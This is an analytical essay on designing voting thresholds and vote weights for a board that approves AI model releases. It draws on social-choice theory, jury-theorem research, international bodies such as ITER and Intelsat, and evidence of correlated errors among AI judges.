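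Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. On a general benchmark, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time. On a benchmark about the safety of answers, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual models.

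Using models from different companies did little to reduce linked errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were almost as correlated among leading models from different companies as among models from one company, 0.42 against 0.40. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs also combined models from different companies. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, name shared prompts, information sources and tools as further causes of linked errors, but changing the prompts alone seems to make little difference. On the general benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found that judges with the same style of prompt were no more alike in their errors than judges with different styles.

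Adding weaker models to a board can make its errors more independent and still leave it less accurate than a few strong models. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority's accuracy rose only from 90% to 91.5%, and the three leading models on their own had reached 93%.

For the board of five, this suggests counting a panel of AI reviewers as one or two opinions, even if nine models agree, and not filling several seats with them. Giving reviewers different work is more promising, whether they are people or models. The safety researcher might commission her own attacks on the model while the security official examines how criminals have used its predecessors. If both then approve, their agreement rests on two bodies of evidence.

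### Estimating the numbers

A designer needs to know how often members approve good and bad releases, how correlated their errors are, and κ. Measuring the first two requires cases with known answers. The designer could assemble files on older models whose performance in use is now known, and plant faults in some of the files, as Li and Hai did with programs. Members would vote on each file privately before any discussion, so that the votes reflect each member's own judgment.

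Estimating how often a member is right takes many cases. Hossain and colleagues estimate that about 100 trusted examples are needed, and Kohli's estimates stabilized at about 200. A board that decides on ten releases a year would take a decade to collect 100 from its own work, so it would have to rely on exercises, where members may be more or less careful than in real decisions. Even then, the results are rough. If a member approves 40 of 50 good releases, her true approval rate for good releases could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

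Such errors can change the best number of approvals. If the members really approve 35% of bad releases rather than 25%, then at κ = 2 requiring three approvals gives a loss of 0.53 and requiring four gives 0.37. If the original figures are right, the loss with four approvals is only 0.03 higher than with three, and with the shared errors in the example above it is only 0.02 higher. A designer who is unsure of the estimates should therefore require four, since in these cases that adds at most 0.03 to the loss and may reduce it by 0.16.

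Judging members by how often they agree with their colleagues, instead of against known answers, fails when members share the same errors, because five members who make the same mistake all look accurate. Kohli tried a standard method of this kind on one of his sets, and it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

A low average correlation between votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues changed the correct answers on selected items so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong on them together. The correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions became less reliable. A board should therefore check which members are wrong together and on what kind of release.

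To estimate κ, the designer can get the odds that a proposal is bad from past cases that have since been settled, if enough of them resemble the models now before the board. The designer also has to measure the harm from a successful cyberattack and the harm from a delayed repair tool in the same unit, such as money or days of lost hospital service, which nobody can do precisely.

Designers often don't need an exact value for κ. The loss from each threshold is linear in κ, so they can plot the lines and see which threshold has the lowest loss across the plausible range. If κ lies between 0.5 and 2, three approvals are always best on the board with independent errors, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change the choice. If the range runs from 1 to 10, the best threshold changes from three to four at κ = 2.3. Requiring four approvals adds 0.12 to the loss if κ is actually 1, while requiring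 three adds 0.67 if κ is actually 10. Four is therefore the better choice unless the low values are much more likely.

If the designer is unsure only about how much harm a false approval would do, and can assign probabilities to the possible values of κ, she needs only their average, again because the loss is linear in κ. Suppose κ is probably 2, but there is a 5% chance that the model could help cause a disaster that would make it 200. The average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 200 = 11.9, so the board should require four approvals, although three would be best if κ were 2. This works only if the members accept a single comparison of harms. If each has a different κ, averaging the figures requires deciding how much each member's values count.

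## Setting thresholds and vote weights when members value outcomes differently

So far, all members have shared one κ. Suppose now that they still agree on the evidence and on which releases are good, but disagree about how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. Each member still approves 80% of good releases and 25% of bad ones, with independent errors. Because their values of κ differ, they want different thresholds.

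| Member | κ | Loss with 3 approvals | Loss with 4 | Loss with 5 | Preferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Investors' director | 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Public-interest member | 4 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 4 |
| Safety researcher | 10 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 4 |
| Security official | 40 | 4.20 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 5 |

The median preferred threshold is four, and no other threshold would beat it in a majority vote. The last three members in the table would vote for four over three, and everyone but the security official would vote for four over five.

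The median is also hard to manipulate. Averaging the five values of κ would give 11.4, which also leads to a four-approval rule. But the security official could then claim a κ of 130, raise the average to 29.4 and get the unanimity rule she wants. Exaggerating would not change the median, because her κ is already above it.

A threshold of four leaves the executive and the security official least satisfied. His loss is 0.12 higher than under his preferred rule, and hers is 0.18 higher than under hers. Each loss is a multiple of the harm that member sees in refusing every good model, so these figures don't show which of them is worse off. The median avoids this comparison because it depends only on the order of the members' preferences, but this also means it doesn't reflect how strongly anyone objects. The security official still prefers requiring four approvals to banning all releases, which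 would give her a loss of 1. She would prefer the ban if her κ were above 47.

All this assumes that members vote on the evidence without applying their own κ. If the security official voted against every release, a release would need approval from all four other members, and the board would pass only 41% of good releases instead of 74%. The charter can make this less likely by having members vote on whether the safeguards meet a written standard, rather than on whether the company should release the model.

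### When members disagree about which releases are good

Now suppose the members have no common standard. The executive wants a release that the security official would refuse even if both knew exactly what would follow. Neither is making a mistake, so the designer can no longer choose a threshold by counting errors.

Kenneth May gave a different kind of reason in 1952. He proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result, possibly a tie, for every set of votes. It must treat all members alike, so that swapping two members' votes doesn't change the result. It must treat the options alike, so that the result reverses if every member reverses their vote. Finally, if an option is tied or ahead and a member switches to it, that option must win.

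If all five members of a board vote, a rule that treats them alike can depend only on the number of approvals. If an extra approval also never counts against a release, the rule must approve the release when at least k members vote for it. Refusal then takes 6 − k votes. Treating approval and refusal alike requires k = 6 − k, so k is 3.

May's theorem doesn't require a designer to compare harms or guess who will want what. But its third condition requires the voting rule to treat release and refusal equally, and many people who set up approval boards would say the two don't deserve equal treatment, because a release is harder to undo than a refusal. A designer who agrees with them can reject this condition, but should be able to explain why one option deserves the advantage.

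Douglas Rae's 1969 argument for majority rule starts from a member who doesn't know which side she will be on and wants the rule that most often gives her the outcome she prefers. Suppose each of the five members is equally likely to want or oppose a release, independently of the others.

| Approvals needed | She gets her way | The board approves against her wishes | The board refuses against her wishes |
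|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 69% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 62.5% | 3% | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 53% | 0% | 47% |

Rae conjectured that majority rule is best in general, and others proved it in 1972. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives a much shorter proof. Whatever the members turn out to want, siding with the larger group satisfies more of them than siding with the smaller one. Majority rule does this every time, so no other rule can satisfy more members on average.

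They also show that if all members are equally likely to want a change, each of them prefers majority rule, however small that likelihood is. Even members who each expect to oppose 99 releases in 100 would choose it over a higher threshold, because the threshold matters only when some members want the release. If three of the five want it, any given member is more likely to be among the three than the two, so she would choose to let the three decide.

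Rae's argument is weaker when members can foresee which side they will usually take, as they often can on a board whose seats belong to particular interests. Suppose the executive and the investors' director each want 90% of proposed releases approved, the public-interest member wants half approved, and the security official and the safety researcher each want 20% approved. Majority rule still satisfies the most members on average. But the executive does best when release requires two approvals, the public-interest member when it requires three, and the security official when it requires four. Raising the threshold from three to four would increase the share of decisions that go the security official's way from 58% to 84%, and cut the executive's share from 65% to 26%. Rae's argument won't persuade the executive to accept a threshold of three, though it might have before she knew which seat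 she would hold.

By contrast, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that majority rule has no special status. They asked what voting rule a person would want before knowing which decisions it would govern. A higher threshold reduces the harm that others can do her by outvoting her, and unanimity eliminates it. But a higher threshold also increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement, steeply near unanimity, because each member can then hold out for concessions. The best threshold minimizes the sum of this harm and effort, and it can lie anywhere from one vote to all of them.

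In the table above, raising the threshold from three to five cuts the approvals a member doesn't want from 16% of decisions to zero, but raises the refusals she doesn't want from 16% to 47%. Buchanan and Tullock's first cost covers only the harm a group does to its members by acting. But a hospital that loses money and data because a board held back a repair tool is also harmed by the board's decision. A designer who uses their framework should therefore count unwanted refusals separately from the cost of bargaining.

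### When an unwanted approval does more harm

The two kinds of unwanted outcome need not be equally bad. Suppose a refusal costs each member who wanted the release one unit, and an approval costs each member who opposed it r units. If a of the n members want the release, refusing it costs a units in total and approving it costs r × (n − a). The board should therefore approve when

a ÷ (n − a) > r,

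that is, when the number of approvers divided by the number of refusers exceeds r. Solving for a gives the threshold: k is the smallest whole number that is at least

n × r ÷ (1 + r).

When r is 1, this gives the majority rule that Rae favoured. For the board of five, the best threshold is four if r is between 1.5 and 4, and five if r is above 4. The last table gives the same answer. In every 32 proposals, raising the threshold from four to five spares a member one unwanted approval but adds four unwanted refusals, so it helps only if an unwanted approval is more than four times as bad as an unwanted refusal. The formula does not depend on the table's percentages, because it gives the better outcome for each possible split of the votes.

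When members shared aims, unanimity was worthwhile only at a much higher ratio. If good and bad proposals are equally common, κ is the harm of a false approval divided by the harm of a false refusal, and unanimity was best only when κ exceeded 28. The thresholds differ because a refusal means something different in each case.

| Vote | Shared aim, fallible judgement: approve if the cost ratio is below | Different aims: approve if the cost ratio is below |
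|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 to 1 | 28 | 4 |
| 5 to 0 | 336 | any value |

When members share an aim, a lone refuser has probably made a mistake, so a vote of four to one is still strong evidence that the release is good. When members have different aims, the lone refuser is right about what she wants and will be worse off if the others outvote her. The other four then gain one unit each and she loses r, so the total is 4 − r. The bottom row differs for the same reason. Five people judging whether a model is safe can all be wrong, so a high enough κ justifies refusing it even after a unanimous yes. Refusing a release protects nobody if all five members want it and they alone bear its consequences.

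These figures help a designer who doesn't know which kind of disagreement the board will have. If the ratio is between 2.3 and 4, four approvals is best under both arguments. Between 4 and 28, four is still best if members share an aim, but unanimity is best if they don't. In that range, the charter could have the board postpone the decision after a vote of four to one so that the dissenter can present her evidence. If she still refuses after the others have heard all of it, she probably has different values. This would not work against a member who hides her aims, and it assumes that members' errors are independent.

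The formula for r requires comparing one person's harm with another's, which May's theorem does not. No test result can settle whether a security official who fears an attack on a power grid stands to lose twice or fifty times as much as an executive who loses a quarter's sales. Most of the harm also falls on people who have no vote, such as the patients if a release allows an attack on a hospital. An r that counts only board members' losses can therefore be far too low. If r includes the losses of everyone a member speaks for, the members' stakes will differ, and perhaps their votes should be weighted differently too.

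### Weights for stakes and populations

Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, study votes between two options when members' wishes are private and independent of one another, and nobody can pay for votes. They find that, among rules that give no member a reason to lie, the one with the greatest total benefit to members is a weighted majority. Each member's weight reflects how much she expects to gain when her preferred option wins. The weights must be based on average stakes and set in advance, because a member whose weight depended on how strongly she claimed to feel about the model under review would always claim to feel strongly.

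Suppose the security official usually has three times as much at stake as any colleague. A rule that weights votes by stakes gives her three votes out of seven, so she needs one ally to approve or block a release, and the other four can overrule her only if they all agree. If each member is equally likely to favor or oppose a release, independently of the others, giving everyone one vote loses about 5% of the total benefit of the weighted rule. If she has six times as much at stake, equal votes lose 14%. But the weighted rule then gives her six votes out of ten, so she decides alone. A preliminary draft by Azrieli (2015) shows in general that the loss from "one person, one vote" grows as stakes become more unequal and as members' wishes become harder to predict.

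On a release board, having more at stake is a poor reason to give a member more votes. The investors' director may have the most money at stake in a launch, which is a reason to watch him rather than give him extra votes. Members would also disagree about the stakes, for the same reasons they disagree about releases. A designer who cannot defend a particular set of weights should keep them equal. The 5% in the example is a small loss compared with a permanent quarrel over how much each member's interests count.

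Weighted majorities, including the simple majority, have another advantage that doesn't depend on measuring stakes. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) consider a designer who has no idea how likely each combination of members' wishes is. They prove that only weighted majority rules without ties guarantee that at least one member gets her way more than half the time. Higher thresholds don't guarantee this. If every proposed release pleased three of the board's five members, and each member was pleased equally often, a four-approval rule would refuse every release and each member would get her way only 40% of the time. Majority rule would raise that to 60%. The guarantee is modest, since it may protect only one member, and it again treats approval and refusal alike.

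Another reason to give members unequal weights is that they represent populations of different sizes. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed that countries in a world assembly should have votes in proportion to the square root of their populations. If each citizen took a side on a question as though by tossing a coin, the expected margin between the two sides would grow with the square root of the population. It would be about 800 people in a country of one million and about 8,000 in a country of 100 million. The larger country's delegate would represent a net majority ten times as large, so she should have ten times the weight, even though her country has a hundred times as many people.

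But opinions within a country are not independent of one another, as coin tosses are. If people share news, laws and risks, they may split 60 to 40 whatever the country's size, and vote weights should then be proportional to population. Barbera and Jackson examine the link between weights and population in a separate paper, *On the Weights of Nations*. A global AI body that used the wrong assumption could give a large country ten times too many votes, or ten times too few. Neither assumption fits the board of five neatly, because the security official and the public-interest member may both claim to speak for the same citizens.

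### Weights for contributions

Countries that set up joint projects often give more votes to members that pay more or use the project more. This helps persuade rich or powerful countries to join, whether or not they have the most to gain or lose from each decision.

ITER, the international fusion energy project in France, weights members' votes by their contributions for routine decisions, but gives members a veto where they have more to lose. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires the council to try to reach consensus before it uses weighted votes. Decisions on the total budget, changes to how members share the cost, new members and the weighting system must be unanimous. Decisions on health, safety, licensing and the environment also need the consent of the host, the European side,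 on whose territory an accident would happen.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the seabed outside national waters, divides the members of its council into groups with different interests, such as countries that invest in mining and countries that use the metals, rather than giving any country extra votes. If consensus fails, an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one of four groups can block it. This protects each group's interests without assigning them a numerical weight, but it gives each group a veto.

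Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system, based members' votes on how much they used it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5%. The other members' votes therefore had no effect on questions that needed only a majority. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes and a further 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. Members took most early decisions unanimously, though nobody can tell from that whether the smaller ones agreed or saw no point in resisting.

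Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to an international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Owners would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founding countries 15% between them. Countries that kept to agreed limits would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and amending the treaty would all need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could not do any of these alone.

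The details weaken that protection. Only countries would vote, so shares that companies bought would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It would also have that majority at the start, before anyone had bought the shares on sale. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding countries to agree, which means at least six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits this requirement. The United States might therefore be able to deploy a model, and even rewrite the voting rule, on its own. The draft could prevent this by restoring the requirement or by counting the two-thirds against all shares, including those without votes.

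Forethought calls the proposal tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong. But the weakness would be easy to miss in a finished treaty because each percentage looks reasonable by itself. The designer of any body with weighted votes should list the smallest coalitions that can approve a proposal and the smallest that can block one, under every distribution of votes the rules allow.

### Who chooses the rule

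Members who can't agree on a release may not agree on a voting rule either, and they also have to decide how to choose that rule. Buchanan and Tullock raised this problem but, according to Barbera and Jackson, avoided it. Barbera and Jackson instead ask which rules members would keep once adopted. They call a threshold self-stable if no alternative gets enough votes to replace it when members vote under the existing threshold.

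In the first example of this section, a threshold of four approvals is self-stable because two members want a lower threshold, one wants a higher one, and neither side has the four votes needed to change it. When members have different aims, there may be no self-stable threshold. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three each want any given change with probability 1/2, one with probability 3/8 and one with probability 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the threshold is three, the first three voters have enough votes to lower it to two. But at two, the fourth and fifth have enough votes to raise it back to three. The other thresholds are also unstable.

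Either of two precautions prevents this in their model. If the charter rules out thresholds below a majority, the median of the members' preferred thresholds is always self-stable. Alternatively, the charter can set a separate, higher threshold for amendments. With an odd number of members, majority rule for ordinary decisions is always stable if all but one must agree to change it. A board of five could therefore approve releases by three votes and amend its rules by four.

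These guarantees assume that an unwanted approval and an unwanted refusal are equally bad. If all members share the same r, a similar result holds when changing the threshold requires a unanimous vote. The formula for r gives the threshold that minimizes the members' total expected loss, so any other threshold leaves at least one member worse off, and she will vote against it. If members have different values of r, the formula gives no common threshold for the unanimity rule to protect.

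Whatever the members' aims, amending the rules should never be easier than approving a release. If a release needs four votes but an amendment needs only three, three members who want to release a model can lower the threshold to three and then approve it. California allowed something similar when school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, as Barbera and Jackson describe, voters lowered it to 55% with 53.4% in favour, too small a share to pass a bond under either threshold. This tactic doesn't work when amendments need as many votes as releases, because any group large enough to change the rule could already approve the release.

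Setting the amendment threshold higher still protects a reasonable bargain from a temporary majority, but it also protects a bad bargain. A board whose tests have improved may need to revise its threshold, and under unanimity the member who gains most from the old rule can block the change. If all but one must agree, no single member can do so. The board can also give its rules an expiry date. Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements and promised to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) required two-thirds of the member states, together holding at least two-thirds of the ownership quotas, to approve the change. Forethought's draft treaty also requires a new settlement within five years of the project's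 success or by 2045, whichever comes first. But a country that controls the most powerful AI by then may have little reason to give up votes.

Members should settle the voting rule, like the default, before they know which models it will govern. They may then accept defeats they would otherwise resist. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, distinguish people who judge a decision only by its outcome from people who will accept any outcome of a procedure they approve of, and allow for mixtures of the two. The security official might accept losing a release vote four to one under a charter she signed, but not if the others had lowered the threshold that morning.

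## How the voting rule affects what members reveal and investigate

The error rates so far assume that each member votes on her own evidence. Even a member who shares all her colleagues' aims may have good reason not to. Her vote changes the result only when she is pivotal, so she should choose the vote that would be better in that case. But she is pivotal only if her colleagues have voted in a particular way, and their votes reflect evidence she has not seen. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that rational members with a common aim will therefore sometimes vote against their own evidence, which undermines the usual reading of Condorcet's jury theorem.

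### Voting as if one vote decides

Suppose all five members have a κ of 4 and, as before, each independently finds good evidence for 80% of good releases and 25% of bad ones. The charter requires unanimity, and the safety researcher's tests have gone badly. Because any refusal blocks the release, her vote matters only if the other four all approve. If they vote sincerely, their approval means that all four found good evidence. Four good findings and one bad one are 3.2⁴ × 0.27 ≈ 28 times as likely for a good release as for a bad one. Since 28 exceeds her κ of 4, she should approve despite her own test results.

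If four approvals are enough, she is pivotal when three colleagues approve and one refuses. If her own result is bad, the board has three good findings and two bad ones, a combination only 2.3 times as likely for a good release as for a bad one. That is less than 4, so she refuses. If her result is good, the ratio is 28 and she approves, so she votes sincerely in both cases.

If three approvals are required, her vote decides the outcome only when the others split evenly. In that case, even good evidence of her own brings the ratio to only 2.3, so she should vote to refuse no matter what she has seen.

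These are the ratios that determined the best threshold earlier. When members share a κ, the threshold that suits that κ also makes it rational to vote sincerely. If the threshold is too high, members with bad evidence have a reason to approve, and if it is too low, members with good evidence have a reason to refuse.

Under unanimity the reasoning cannot stop with everyone approving, because four approvals would then reveal nothing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out where it does stop for juries, which convict only if all jurors agree. On the board of five, members with good evidence always approve. Those with bad evidence approve with a probability s that leaves them indifferent when the other four have approved:

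((0.8 + 0.2s) ÷ (0.25 + 0.75s))⁴ × (0.2 ÷ 0.75) = 4

The solution is s ≈ 0.24, so a member with bad evidence approves about a quarter of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Good releases approved | Bad releases approved | Loss when κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere votes | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.68 |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 43.9% | 1.5% | 0.62 |
| Four approvals, sincere votes | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.33 |

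Strategic voting makes unanimity slightly better overall, but removes nearly all of the rule's extra protection against bad releases. A board that requires unanimity then approves about as many bad releases as one with a threshold of four, and rejects 30 more good releases in every hundred.

Adding members makes this worse. By the same calculation, a board of nine that requires unanimity approves 1.9% of bad releases and only 41% of good ones, and a board of 25 approves 2.3% and 39%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that, under unanimity, a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. In their model, if conviction requires any fixed share of votes below 100%, the chance of a wrong verdict approaches zero as the jury grows, but this again assumes that jurors' errors are independent.

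People vote this way, at least in part. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and asked them to work out which of two jars an experimenter had chosen. Each person privately saw one ball, which matched the jar 70% of the time. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity, and some could take a straw poll first. Under unanimity without a poll, the theory predicts that people whose ball suggests innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The actual figures were a little over a third and almost half.

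The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted that unanimity would lead to more wrongful convictions than majority rule, but it led to fewer. Real voters are erratic, and under unanimity a single stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction. A release board that requires unanimity therefore probably stops some bad releases that a lower threshold would let through. But a unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because some members vote for release despite their doubts, assuming that the others know better.

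### Members with different cost ratios

No threshold can make everyone vote sincerely if their values of κ are far apart. Suppose the five members have the values used earlier, from 1 for the executive to 40 for the security official, and the charter requires four approvals. A pivotal member with bad evidence faces a ratio of 2.3, which is enough for the executive and the investors' director, so both approve whatever they see. With good evidence the ratio is 28, still too low for the security official, so she always refuses.

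The two remaining members should now take into account that a release needs both of their votes, since two other members are certain to approve and one is certain to refuse. Each one's vote changes the outcome only if the other approves, and two good findings give a ratio of 3.2² ≈ 10.2. This is enough for the public-interest member and just enough for the safety researcher, so both vote according to their evidence.

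| Member | κ | Vote on good evidence | Vote on bad evidence | Loss if all vote sincerely | Loss with these votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 1 | Approve | Approve | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Investors' director | 2 | Approve | Approve | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Public-interest member | 4 | Approve | Refuse | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Safety researcher | 10 | Approve | Refuse | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Security official | 40 | Refuse | Refuse | 0.89 | 2.86 |

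No member can do better by changing her vote, given how the others vote. Yet all five are worse off than if everyone had voted sincerely, including the three who departed from their evidence. The board's decision now depends on only two members' evidence, and it approves 64% of good releases instead of 74%, and 6.3% of bad ones instead of 1.6%. The arrangement is also fragile, because if the safety researcher's κ were 11, two good findings would no longer be enough for her to approve. She too would then have reason to refuse, and no release could get four approvals.

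A designer would see little of this in the minutes. An executive who always approves and a security official who always refuses seem to have fixed opinions, but either may be withholding test results that would change the others' minds.

### What discussion can repair

Members could remedy this by sharing their evidence before they vote. If all five did so honestly, each would know how many of the five findings were good and would approve if that number reached her preferred threshold. Under the four-approval rule, the board would then release a model exactly when at least four findings were good, restoring the lower losses in the table.

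But members who have an incentive to vote against the evidence also have an incentive to misreport it. The executive's report changes the outcome when exactly three of his colleagues have good findings. Three good findings are enough for him, so if his own finding is bad, he gains by claiming that his tests went well. The security official gains by reporting a problem she did not find, because four good findings are not enough for her.

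Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that it is rational for jurors to answer a straw poll honestly if they would all agree on a verdict after pooling their evidence. On this board, with a threshold of four, honesty is rational if every member's κ lies between 2.3 and 28. Members' κ can therefore differ more than tenfold without giving anyone a reason to lie, though a member outside that range could create one.

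In 2001, Hao Li, Sherwin Rosen and Wing Suen reached a bleaker conclusion about a two-member committee whose evidence varies by degree. If the members' standards differ at all, neither will report exactly what she has seen, because each would shade her report towards the result she tends to prefer and the other would discount it. They can convey only coarse categories, such as "strong", "middling" or "weak". The committee still learns something from these reports, but it learns little more from a detailed risk score than from a yes or a no when the member's leanings are known.

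Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved in 2007 that if members can talk freely before they vote, every threshold from two approvals to one short of unanimity allows the same set of outcomes. Suppose all five members vote for whatever the discussion pointed to. One member voting differently cannot change the outcome, whether the board needs two, three or four approvals, so nobody has a reason to do it. Under unanimity, one member can block the release, so members can hold only to agreements that each of them still accepts when the vote comes. The proof does not show which of the possible outcomes a particular board will reach, and the threshold may still influence that.

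Discussion works better in laboratory groups than the pessimistic models suggest. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups with either common or conflicting interests decide by simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different results, in the directions the theory predicted. When participants could talk, the differences between the rules shrank and decisions improved under all three. People mostly told the whole group what they had seen, even when some could have gained by lying.

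That is only partly good news for a designer. A volunteer who lies about a coloured ball gains a few dollars at most, and many people will not lie for so little. The investors' director who expects to sell a stake next month has far more to gain from lying. Discussion was also free in these experiments. When later experiments charged participants for communicating, people talked less, except in groups that needed a consensus, and the differences between voting rules returned. Busy experts who must read long test reports before they can say anything useful are more like the participants in those later experiments.

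Evidence that others can check is a safer basis for discussion than trust. The executive can claim that a test went well, but he cannot easily fake a convincing log of a test that never took place. If the board demands logs, he can still withhold a bad one, but colleagues who know he had the test run should take the missing log as a sign that it went badly.

### Who does the investigating

Members must first have some evidence to share, and gathering it takes time. Suppose all five have a κ of 2 and the board requires three approvals. If a member decided alone, studying the test logs would reduce her expected loss by 0.30, from 1 to 0.70. As one of five, if her colleagues all do their work, she can skip the logs and vote no every time, and her expected loss rises only from 0.26 to 0.28. If the effort of studying the logs outweighs that small difference, she is better off not doing it. Each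 colleague would benefit from her work as much as she would, but she alone would have to do it. Economists call this free-riding. When several members reason this way, the board votes with very little evidence.

The voting threshold affects how much members investigate, but researchers disagree about whether raising it makes them investigate more or less. Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that very high thresholds are often a mistake because they discourage members from informing themselves. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite result for a committee that gathers evidence together and decides after each round whether to continue. More varied preferences and stricter voting rules made the committee deliberate for longer and decide more accurately, because it had to satisfy its more reluctant members before it could stop. The paper also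 found that majority rule was more vulnerable to impatience. On a five-member release board, three members eager to meet a launch date could end the inquiry under majority rule, but not if ending it required all five votes.

Both models leave out the company, which has most of the evidence and wants approval. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) adds an outsider of this kind, a lobbyist who wants approval whether the proposal is good or bad. The lobbyist first designs a test and publishes its result. Each member can then pay to investigate further in private before they all vote. Members all want to pass good proposals and reject bad ones, but some need to be more certain than others before they approve.

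Akkar proves that the best rule is to let the most demanding member decide alone. Under that rule, the board is at least as likely to approve a good proposal as it would be under any other rule for a simultaneous vote. It is also no more likely to approve a bad one, and no member bears a higher cost of investigation.

Suppose first that the members of the board of five cannot investigate for themselves. The company gains nothing from a test that good models sometimes fail, so it designs one that they always pass. If bad models pass with probability x, a good model is 1 ÷ x times as likely to pass as a bad one, and a member approves if that ratio is at least her κ. The company therefore sets x as high as the member whose vote it needs will accept, which is 1 ÷ her κ.

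| Rule | Member the company must satisfy | Bad releases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | Public-interest member (κ = 4) | 25% |
| Four approvals | Safety researcher (κ = 10) | 10% |
| Unanimity, or the security official alone | Security official (κ = 40) | 2.5% |

All the good models pass in each case. A test tailored so closely to the security official benefits her colleagues but not her, since her loss is 40 × 0.025 = 1, the same as if she refused everything. If she can also investigate, the company has to offer a test good enough that further work is not worth her effort, and she may then gain too.

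In Akkar's model, no other voting rule does better by getting more members to investigate, because the company can always prevent the extra investigation. A test result that satisfies the most demanding member also satisfies everyone else, so if no member expects the others to look further, none has a reason to. The company can use the same test under any voting rule and win approval at least as often. It would switch to a different test only to win more approvals, and because every good AI model already passes, all the extra approvals would be of bad ones.

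This argument for giving the decision to the security official depends on her agreeing with the others about what is beneficial. She has to want a good model released once she is sure that it is good. If she would oppose the release even then, no test can persuade her, the company has no reason to run an informative one, and the board never approves anything because she alone decides. The result applies to members who differ in how much proof they need. It doesn't cover members who want different things, and a member who hides her aims can appear only to need more proof.

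Unlike most real companies, the company in the model can also run any test it likes at no cost, and it commits to publishing the result. A real company could break that commitment by running a test ten times and publishing the best result. Akkar gives an example in which the company has only two tests to choose from, and one committee member needs to be 80% sure to approve a proposal while the other needs to be 60% sure. If the stricter member decides, the committee approves 80% of good proposals and blocks 80% of bad ones. If the other member decides, it approves all the good ones but blocks only a third of the bad. Which arrangement is better again depends on κ.

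Finally, Akkar assumes that when members could behave in several self-consistent ways, they settle on the one the lobbyist likes best. If each member instead expected her colleagues to keep investigating, she might have a reason to investigate too, in case their findings left the decision to her. The result therefore describes a rather passive board. It is a strong reason to make the company answer the most sceptical member's questions to her satisfaction, but a weaker reason to let her decide.

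### The order of voting at the FDA

When members vote in turn, the board can lose evidence even if they all investigate and mean to report honestly. Suppose the five members each have a κ of 2, vote aloud, and choose whatever the evidence so far favours. If the first two approve, a third member whose own evidence is unfavourable faces a ratio of 3.2² × 0.27 ≈ 2.7, which is above her κ of 2, so she approves as well. The last two therefore learn nothing from her vote, and they approve for the same reason. For one bad release in 16, the first two members will both have misleading evidence, and the board will approve the release by five votes to nil.

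The FDA's advisory committees used to vote this way, aloud and in turn. In 2007 the agency moved to simultaneous voting, which The Gray Sheet's *FDA Proposes Changes To Advisory Committee Voting Procedures* says was meant to stop members from influencing one another. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, explain that members still voted publicly, but visibly and all at once. They link the preference for public votes to the widespread suspicion that experts collude with drug companies.

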